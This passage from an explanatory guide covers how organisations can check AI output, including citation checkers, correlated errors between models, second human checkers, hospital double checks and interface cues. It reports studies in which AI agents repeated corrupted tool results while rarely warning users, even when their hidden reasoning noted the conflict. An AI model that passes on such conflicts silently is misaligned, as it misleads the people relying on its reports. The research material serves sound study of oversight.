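Reading every cited source takes time, so organisations may want software to do the second check. *GANDR* (2026) describes an AI tool that labels each claim in a legal answer as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Its developers compared the tool's labels with those of two annotators trained in law. The tool caught 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned, and the annotators agreed that 80.2% of the claims it flagged needed attention. It was much less reliable at identifying what was wrong, matching the annotators' label only 45.8% of the time.

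The 87.5% would probably not hold for an ordinary document. The developers drew equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four labels, so the tool had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. Their figures imply that the annotators questioned 11 of the 35 claims it had passed. If the tool flagged 20 of a document's 100 claims and passed the other 80, then in the same proportions it would catch 16 questionable claims and miss about 25, a detection rate of 39%. The test also left out claims the tool had dropped when it split up the answer.

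Other tests suggest that automated checkers are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge and human researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim. They also judged whether each claim had full support, and in 85% of their disagreements on that question, the AI accepted a claim that the researchers had not. Agreement on citations rose to 81% when the researchers excluded the system that had produced most of the confusingly worded claims.

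An AI judge needs the text of the source to check a citation. Without it, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the judge scores how plausible the citation looks, not whether it is valid. The question also has to be specific. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook is on exactly the right topic but defines the series as an infinite sum. Six AI judges disagreed more than twice as often about whether sources were relevant as about whether they supported the claim, usually because a source was on topic but the claim was wrong. It is therefore better to ask which passage supports the claim and whether any passage contradicts it than to ask whether the source is good.

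Given these error rates, an automated check is most useful for deciding which citations a person should read first. A person should still read the sources for the most important claims, including claims the software passed.

### When the source itself is wrong

A citation can pass both checks and still lead to a false claim. GPTZero showed three AI products repeating false claims from one of the PwC reports. A chatbot's citation of that report for one of those claims would pass, because the report exists and contains the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability. A checker has to trace an important claim back to whoever collected the data or observed the event.

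AI agents often fail to check facts against a second source when their tools return false information. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the information that 14 models received from a web search, from another AI that summarised documents, and from a program that did calculations. For example, a search for Germany's current chancellor might return results naming a former one, Olaf Scholz. When the false information was plausible, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. Even when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

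Many of the models would have done better without the tool. On search questions they had answered correctly from memory, plausible false results led them to a wrong answer 56.4% of the time. In a smaller version of the search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated the false information about half the time.

Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the models' answers that repeated false information included a warning. A user who saw only the final answer would have missed problems that appeared in the written reasoning. For two models, that reasoning mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten of the calculations where they gave the false result, and it often included the correct number.

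Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on six of the models. One was to verify conflicting results by using the tools again, and another was to compare results with the models' existing knowledge.

| Instruction | False search results repeated | False summaries repeated | False calculations repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool use | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
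| Compare with existing knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |

Telling the model to verify did little harm when the tools were right, but it left most of the errors in place. Telling it to compare reduced errors more for search and summaries, but also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were correct. An instruction to verify is much like telling a clerk to review carefully, because it doesn't specify a second source. Repeating a search with the same faulty tool doesn't provide one either.

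The researchers corrupted the tools on purpose, so these percentages describe what happens when a tool is wrong and don't measure how often that occurs. They are still a good reason not to let the AI that read an invoice also look up the supplier record and decide whether the two agree. If the lookup returns the wrong account, the AI may adopt it without mentioning the conflict. Ordinary software should fetch the account number, compare it with the one on the form and record the result where the AI can't change it.

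### Recording the passage

Another person can repeat a check only if they can find what the first person relied on. A note such as "Checked against annual report" is not enough, because it leaves out the edition, the page and how the checker interpreted it. A usable record for the earlier claim that a company's revenue was £8.2 million might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Revenue was £8.2 million |
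| Work and version | The company's 2025 annual report, first edition |
| Place | Page 41, income statement |
| Passage | "Revenue: £8.2m (2024: £7.2m)" |
| Saved copy | PDF downloaded on 3 November 2026 |
| Result | Supports the revenue figure; gives no reason for the growth |
| Checker | Name and date |

A saved copy is useful because web pages change and disappear. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that adopted a similar rule after filing AI-generated errors. The firm now requires a PDF of the court's decision for every quotation or parenthetical citation. The PDF shows that the decision exists, but the checker should also mark the relevant passage so the next person doesn't have to read the whole decision to find it.

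The checker should copy enough of the passage to preserve its meaning, including any condition or exception in the next sentence. If the source supports only part of the claim, the checker should record which part still lacks support, so that nobody later assumes the whole claim was confirmed. If a figure comes from a news story or a consultant's report, the checker should also note where the author got it and, if that was another report, check that report.

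Bank details need a similar record, with the contract or confirmation supporting the account number, the date of the last change and the phone number the employee called. Claims that something does not exist are harder to document, because there is no passage to copy. If an AI reports that a supplier has no unpaid invoices, the checker can record which ledger they searched, for which dates and under which supplier number. Another person can then run the same search, and may notice that it left out invoices under the supplier's former name.

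## Using a second model or a second person as the checker

Most of the 70 wrong cost categories in the invoice example would pass the recomputation and second-source checks, because many companies have no record to compare them with. The company can still have another person or another AI model make the same judgement. How much this helps depends on how many errors each checker misses and how often they miss the same ones.

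### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose an error gets through only if both checkers accept it. If p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the error correlation, the share of errors that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the share of errors that both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the excess over that share. To derive the second term, we can score each error 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. The standard deviation of a checker's scores is then √(p(1−p)). Multiplying the two checkers' standard deviations by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the excess over p₁p₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to pairs of AI models, but the formula works equally well for people.

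If each checker misses 37% of the wrong cost categories, the overall miss rate assumed earlier for the clerk, one checker leaves 26 of the 70 errors. Two independent checkers leave 70 × 0.37², or about 10. If the correlation between their misses is 0.4, they leave about 16. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a miss rate of 69%, which Beck and colleagues measured for errors that depended on reporting rules.

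| Checkers | Error correlation | Errors left if each misses 37% | Errors left if each misses 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 26 | 48 |
| Two | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| Two | 0.4 | 16 | 39 |
| Two | 1 | 26 | 48 |

Two checkers together can miss almost as many errors as the better one misses alone, but never more. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of one checker that misses 10% of errors and another that misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of errors get past both, but that rises to 5% if the weaker checker also misses everything the better one misses.

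Checkers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the 70 errors are hard and half are easy, and each checker misses 64% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. The average miss rate is still 37%, but about 15 errors would get past both checkers instead of 10, and nearly all of them would be hard. The error correlation would be about 0.31.

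The formula assumes that one objection is enough to stop an invoice and that somebody then corrects it. If the first clerk can dismiss the second clerk's objection, more errors get through. Stopping an invoice on any objection also causes more false alarms. If each checker independently flags 1% of the 9,800 correct invoices, the company has to look at 195 false alarms instead of 98.

A company can't work out from its ordinary records how strongly its two checkers' errors are correlated, because an invoice with an error that both missed looks the same as a correct one. To measure the correlation, it needs errors it already knows about, such as ones it planted deliberately.

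### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI model usually costs much less than a second person, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

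Models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. The models they tested are now old. If the pattern still holds, replacing both models with better ones will reduce the number of errors, but the second model will repeat a larger share of those that remain.

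Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

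effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so the annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' did.

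In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A company that accepted only unanimous answers would have needed people to review the other 681 items. Many of the items were ambiguous sentence pairs, so the models would probably do better on invoices. But if nine models can agree and still be wrong about one time in eleven, agreement between two is weak evidence that a difficult judgement is right.

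Newer models still share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared how language models and two inexpensive classifiers rated material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The classifiers give a probability for each permitted answer. The language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeated 96% of the errors that one classifier had made with the most confidence, and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 50% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

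Rao and Callison-Burch counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human raters' verdict, and some differences may reflect conventions the models weren't given. On most rating scales, for example, nearly all the models gave lower ratings than people. The same could happen with cost categories. If a company books software training under "IT" but its written rules don't include this, any number of models may agree on "staff development". Adding the convention to the rules would help more than adding another model.

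### A different model or a better one

Pairing models from different developers did not consistently reduce shared errors in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether statements were true, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

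This is partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the share with the second classifier was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The formula also shows why a lower correlation helps so little. If two checkers each miss 37% of the 70 wrong cost categories, reducing their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the number of uncaught errors from 15.5 to 13.8. Replacing one checker with another that misses only 25%, while the correlation stays at 0.36, lowers the number to 11.7.

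Individual pairs of models differed far more than the averages did. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the set of statements. A company should therefore test specific pairs on its own documents instead of relying on the models having different developers.

An experiment on reviewing AI output gives more support to using a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude.

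But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Its single review caught 64 errors, as many as the original model's two reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces for which every review had worked. The mixed pair caught 57% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Given each reviewer's total misses, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors if their misses had been independent, so Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. The pair was also among the best that Song could form from repeated reviews. Across all combinations, mixed pairs caught between 45% and 57% of the errors, and same-model pairs caught between 30% and 43%. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by looking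 for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors caught by the original model, which wrote many of its reviews in English.

A weak second model is a poor choice even if it comes from another developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least capable reviewer in the experiment, caught 20% of the planted errors per review when it had the original instructions, compared with 27% for the model that had written the material. Even GPT-5.4, with the original instructions, caught 58% of factual errors but only 21% of the errors in which a needed function was missing.

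A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its knowledge. Song's analysis suggests that such gaps sometimes led the outside reviewers to flag a real tool or feature as non-existent. In an accounts department, a model might flag a supplier that changed its name after the model's training ended.

### Fresh context and withholding the first answer

If a model checks its work in the conversation that produced it, its earlier reasoning is still part of its input. Fresh context means starting a new session that contains only what the checker needs. Song found little benefit from this. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 on F1, compared with 27.1 for reviews in the original conversation, and the difference was not statistically significant. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of planted errors caught with the share of flagged problems that were planted errors.

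The new sessions also left out the original request, so the experiment didn't test the effect of fresh context alone. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7, significantly lower than a review in a new session. Starting a new session is still a reasonable default because it takes almost no effort, but a company shouldn't expect it to turn the same model into an independent checker.

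A stricter check withholds the first model's answer from the second. The software gives the second model the invoice and asks it to choose a category, rather than asking whether "office supplies" is right. Ordinary code then compares the two choices, just as double data entry compares two typed values.

Comparing the two models' answers helps even if the second model is no more accurate than the first. Suppose the second model also gets 26 of the 70 wrongly categorised invoices wrong. If it picks the same wrong category as the first model 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found on the smaller leaderboard, about 16 errors will match and go undetected. The other 10 will show up as mismatches. Both answers are wrong for those 10, so the clerk who settles mismatches should be able to reject both and find the right category.

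The second model still needs the company's rules. When Song gave reviewers only the material and not the original requirements, the scores of the two weaker outside models rose by two or three points and GPT-5.4's hardly changed, but Song didn't test whether these differences were more than chance. Although a model can look for contradictions in a tutorial without the original requirements, it needs the company's threshold to determine whether a €900 laptop belongs under "equipment" or "minor purchases". The company should therefore withhold the first model's category and explanation, but provide the list of categories and the rules for using them.

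Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The method is to give each model two opposite statements separately, such as "this expense is travel" and "this expense is not travel". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share that error.

However, the test misses any error that both models make consistently. In the researchers' example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true statement, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four they reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look correct. The test can therefore reveal shared errors, but two models can pass it and still be unreliable.

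### Teams of people with an AI assistant

Adding an AI to a human team doesn't necessarily help it find more errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce published social science results and look for coding errors. Some teams had no AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some could work only through ChatGPT, without reading the article or looking at the data themselves.

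| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT leading | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as those that could use it. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in minor errors were not. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the teams with AI raised more false alarms, so those teams' main problem was missing errors.

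The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models are far better at reading and running code, and a team led by one would probably reproduce many more results. The comparison between the first two groups may still be relevant, because the people using ChatGPT were free to ignore it and search for errors as the other teams did. The researchers did not establish why the ChatGPT users found fewer errors, but one possibility is that they spent less time reading the code because they were using the assistant. A company that gives its clerks an AI checker should see whether they still do their own checks.

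### Double checks in hospitals

The longest record of using a second person comes from hospitals, where for decades two nurses have often checked a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. The evidence that this prevents errors is thin. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), a systematic review, found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion.

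*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) describes one of the few large trials of double-checking, from 1992. The trial found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a reduction of 29%, but its researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

A simulation that Koyama and colleagues review measured how often nurses caught planted errors. Under a single-check rule, 54% of nurses caught a wrong drug and 9% caught a wrong dose. Under a double-check rule, all of the pairs caught the wrong drug, but only 33% caught the wrong dose. The study involved just 43 pairs of nurses, and the two groups worked with different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may handle more carefully under either rule.

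The way nurses carry out double checks may explain much of the disappointing record. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 ml of paracetamol, can you check it?" Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check, nurses independently checked 36 (1%) and did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%). For the rest, the check was incomplete or missing.

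Mandatory double checks made no detectable difference to the number or potential severity of errors. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Of the 1,577 doses that didn't require a double check, nurses chose to double-check about a quarter, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses may check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a check is necessary. But the study was observational, so the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful in general.

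The results are strong evidence against requiring primed checks for everything. They provide very little evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36, too few to evaluate. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously.

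Staff can easily satisfy a two-signature rule without doing a second check. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of intensive care units in South Africa in which nurses took a drug label to colleagues elsewhere, who signed it without looking at the drug or the patient's chart. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls primed checks "performative at best". One nurse explained that repeating a check on a familiar dose seemed pointless because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

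Nurses also skip some double checks altogether. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which nurses completed between about half and almost all of the required checks. They skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available, and some judged the risk too low to justify a check. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved adherence in some hospitals, although few studies tested them well. Many of the studies counted a recorded second check as adherence, whether or not it was independent.

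Zhao and colleagues recommend defining what an independent check involves, requiring it mainly in high-risk situations and providing enough staff to do it. A nurse standing beside a colleague who has already prepared the syringe can't avoid seeing the dose. Checks are easier to keep independent in an accounts department, because its software can hide the first clerk's answer and send the invoice to whoever is free.

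### When two people share the responsibility

People may also check less carefully because they know someone else is checking. This diffusion of responsibility leads to a drop in effort known as social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured this effect with 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, they supervised an automated system that made 144 diagnoses, such as "temperature high". To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings and see whether they supported it.

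Half of the participants worked alone, while the others believed they shared the supervision with a partner behind a screen. The researchers told the second group that only the team's performance would count. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

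Two people who each checked 112 randomly chosen diagnoses would together have covered about 137. As the 48-minute experiment went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the difference between them grew. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they missed.

Two further experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included automation failures. People who shared the work and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

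A company should record each checker's result separately and tell the checkers it is doing so. If the system stores only "approved by A and B", nobody can tell whether B found anything. Measuring individual performance also requires planting known errors, because a clerk who approves everything is still correct on about 98% of invoices.

Loafing makes a second checker less useful because it raises the miss rates in the formula, even if the error correlation stays the same. Suppose two clerks would each miss 37% of wrong cost categories when working alone, but 50% when they know about each other. With an error correlation of 0.4, both would miss 25 of the month's 70 errors. One clerk working alone would miss 26, so the company would catch one more error a month by paying a second clerk.

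People who believe in double checks can still have this problem. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought double checks justified the resources they took. Yet 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake during a check, and 30% said some colleagues relied too much on the second person. Only 15% said this of themselves. Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that replaced double checks with single ones. Its nurses strongly opposed the change at first, but 18 months later they welcomed it and said it made them feel more accountable.

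### When a second checker is worth having

The earlier formula for when a check pays also applies to a second checker. A second clerk checking cost categories, with a miss rate of 37% and an error correlation of 0.4, would catch about 10 more errors a month. That would save about £200 at the £20 per error assumed earlier, but a one-minute second reading of all 10,000 invoices would cost £5,000.

A second AI model would cost much less but might still not be worth using. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the invoices and a clerk took ten minutes to settle each false alarm, the clerk's time would cost about £500 a month, more than twice what the model saved. The company could reduce this cost by using the second model only for categories that have often been wrong, or by accepting the first model's choice for small amounts.

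For bank details, by contrast, a second reading is worth paying for. If one clerk misses 37% of the 50 errors, between 18 and 19 remain. A second clerk would reduce this to between 11 and 12, again assuming a correlation of 0.4. At £2,000 per error, catching seven more saves £14,000, and the second reading costs £5,000. But using software to compare the details with the supplier record would cost much less and leave only about five errors.

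A second checker is therefore most useful for judgements that would be expensive to get wrong and that no calculation or record can settle. For example, treating a €400,000 payment for building work as a repair rather than an investment can change the company's reported profit. The best person to check that decision is someone who knows something the first checker doesn't, such as the manager who ordered the work. Two accounts clerks reading the same vague description on the invoice are likely to make the same mistake. Discussing it may not help either, just as Panko's groups found no new spreadsheet errors when they worked together.

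Repeating such a judgement without seeing the first answer takes longer than adding a signature. But a quick second reading of every invoice would take 167 hours a month, and in that time a clerk could spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 invoices where a mistake would cost the most.

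## Interface cues that show reviewers where to look

A company may prefer to have one clerk read every invoice, with interface cues marking what deserves a closer look, rather than pay for a second reading of each one. The clerk can ignore these cues, so their value depends on what the clerk does after seeing them.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that only make it feel complete. A link to the right page of a contract makes checking easier. A paragraph explaining why the AI chose "office supplies" may only make the answer feel complete, because it gives the clerk more to read but nothing to compare the answer with. In the studies they reviewed, cues that made checking easier had more reliable effects.

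### Source links and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two kinds of cue, explanations and source links, in one experiment. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, each with an answer from a fictitious AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

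| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. Explanations increased agreement with both. They also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity, since the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

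Links can help people check an answer only if they open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they hadn't. They also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened links. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, which would exaggerate the benefit. Links also made participants more confident even when the AI was wrong, so an unopened link may only make an answer look better. For this reason, Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links could do harm.

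Contradictions within an explanation may also alert readers. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so differences between the questions may explain the gap.

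Explanations can be more useful to someone who can check each step. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that, in an experiment with radiologists, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason step-by-step reasoning worked better is that a radiologist can compare each step with the scan.

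### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes error verifiability, a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Counting correct judgements alone would be misleading, because a reader who accepts every answer is right as often as the AI is.

Their measure therefore sorts the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. It then takes the share of answers in each group that readers judge correctly with the justification, and averages the four shares. The table gives invented figures for a clerk who reads an AI's explanations of its cost categories.

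| AI's category | Clerk's view without the explanation | Correct judgements with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | 95% |
| Right | Doubts it | 80% |
| Wrong | Doubts it | 70% |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 15% |

The average is 65%. A clerk who accepted everything would score 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The explanations in this example are good at removing unjustified doubts, but they also remove 30% of the justified ones.

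In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. That difference is too small to show that seeing the working made them less accurate, but there was no sign that it helped.

For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as the readers. These AI readers agreed only moderately with the students, so the results may not hold for people. Training that made two small models much more accurate did little to improve verifiability. On one set of maths problems, training on human preferences made one model's errors harder to spot. Of the wrong answers that readers would have accepted without seeing the working, the share they caught when shown it fell from 72% to 60%. More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability, perhaps because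 their wrong answers read as well as their right ones.

Rewording the justifications didn't help reviewers, and neither did adding statements of confidence that matched the model's accuracy, but adding outside information did. For maths problems, this meant pointing out where the working was inconsistent with the model's other attempts. For factual questions, it meant adding the results of a fact-check. An accounts department could apply this by showing the account number from the supplier record in place of the AI's explanation of the number.

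### Highlighting doubtful values

A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it writes, and software can use these probabilities to highlight the doubtful ones. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested such highlighting with people who had to choose the car with more cargo space for its length.

The first experiment had no highlighting. In one comparison, the AI tended to give a car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Only 47% of the people using the AI chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked again, though the figure was implausibly small for a large car.

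The second experiment had 120 participants and used GPT-3, a model from 2020. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the error-prone comparison, 26% of the first group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the group with red marks and 58% of the group with both colours. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again.

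The researchers had set up the test so that the errors would usually be in red, yet more than 40% of participants still chose the wrong car. The researchers also gave the model the correct measurements for every other question, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. A company can't count on either condition. For example, confidence signals from the models that Jin and colleagues tested on financial documents often failed to separate right values from wrong ones.

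### Three cues compared in one trial

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with two other cues in a trial of 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had chosen to be good or bad, and answered again.

The first group saw ordinary advice. The second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with the model's less probable words in pink or red. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

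| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice, and so did withholding the answer, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it could matter a lot if real. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with an AI on 100 items, and the AI is right about 90 of them. At the rates in the table, highlighting would prevent about two errors but cause the reviewer to reject about 13 more of the AI's correct answers.

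The reminder worked best on the logic questions, where it significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. None of the cues improved that balance for the jar estimates, which fits the mixed record of general warnings. With ordinary advice, 91% of people moved at least slightly towards a good estimate. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, only 67% did, apparently because many decided it wasn't worth the effort. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

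Highlighting may have worked better in the car task because a red mark pointed to one measurement, which people could look up again. In the trial by Bo and colleagues, the colours were spread across an argument, and participants could not consult anything else. A word can also have a low probability only because the model could have used a synonym. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. With highlighting, confidence on the logic questions also rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

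### Describing where a system tends to fail

A more specific cue describes the situations in which an AI often makes mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) sets out three principles for such descriptions. A description should help people decide whether to rely on the AI and how to correct it, be short and easy to remember, and cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences.

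A cue for invoices might read, "If the supplier has changed banks, the AI often copies the old account number. Compare it with the latest confirmation on file." The clerk then knows when to be suspicious and what to do, which would not be clear from "AI can make mistakes." Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains, but they consider the evidence for targeted cues limited.

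To write such a description, a company has to know which mistakes its AI tends to make. It can find out by sorting recorded mismatches by supplier, field and document layout. It should repeat this analysis whenever it changes the model, because a clerk who looks for the old model's mistakes may overlook the new one's.

### Showing the evidence for every claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface meant to show the evidence for every claim. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. The interface split both the text and the papers into separate claims, then showed which claims in the text had support, which did not, and which claims from the papers the AI had left out. Each researcher also did a similar task with an interface that gave only ordinary citations.

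The detailed display made the participating researchers trust the AI less, but they kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the AI to avoid a demanding task. Many found the extra information useful but the screen cluttered, and they had little time.

The experiment measured reliance by how many characters people changed, so it could miss an important correction that takes only a few keystrokes, such as changing "increased" to "decreased". People may therefore have caught more errors without the experiment detecting it. The results still show that a company can't judge a cue by asking clerks whether they have become more sceptical. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result for false claims written by AI, where a cue about sources increased general scepticism towards AI without significantly reducing the claims' influence.

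### A traffic light for medical advice

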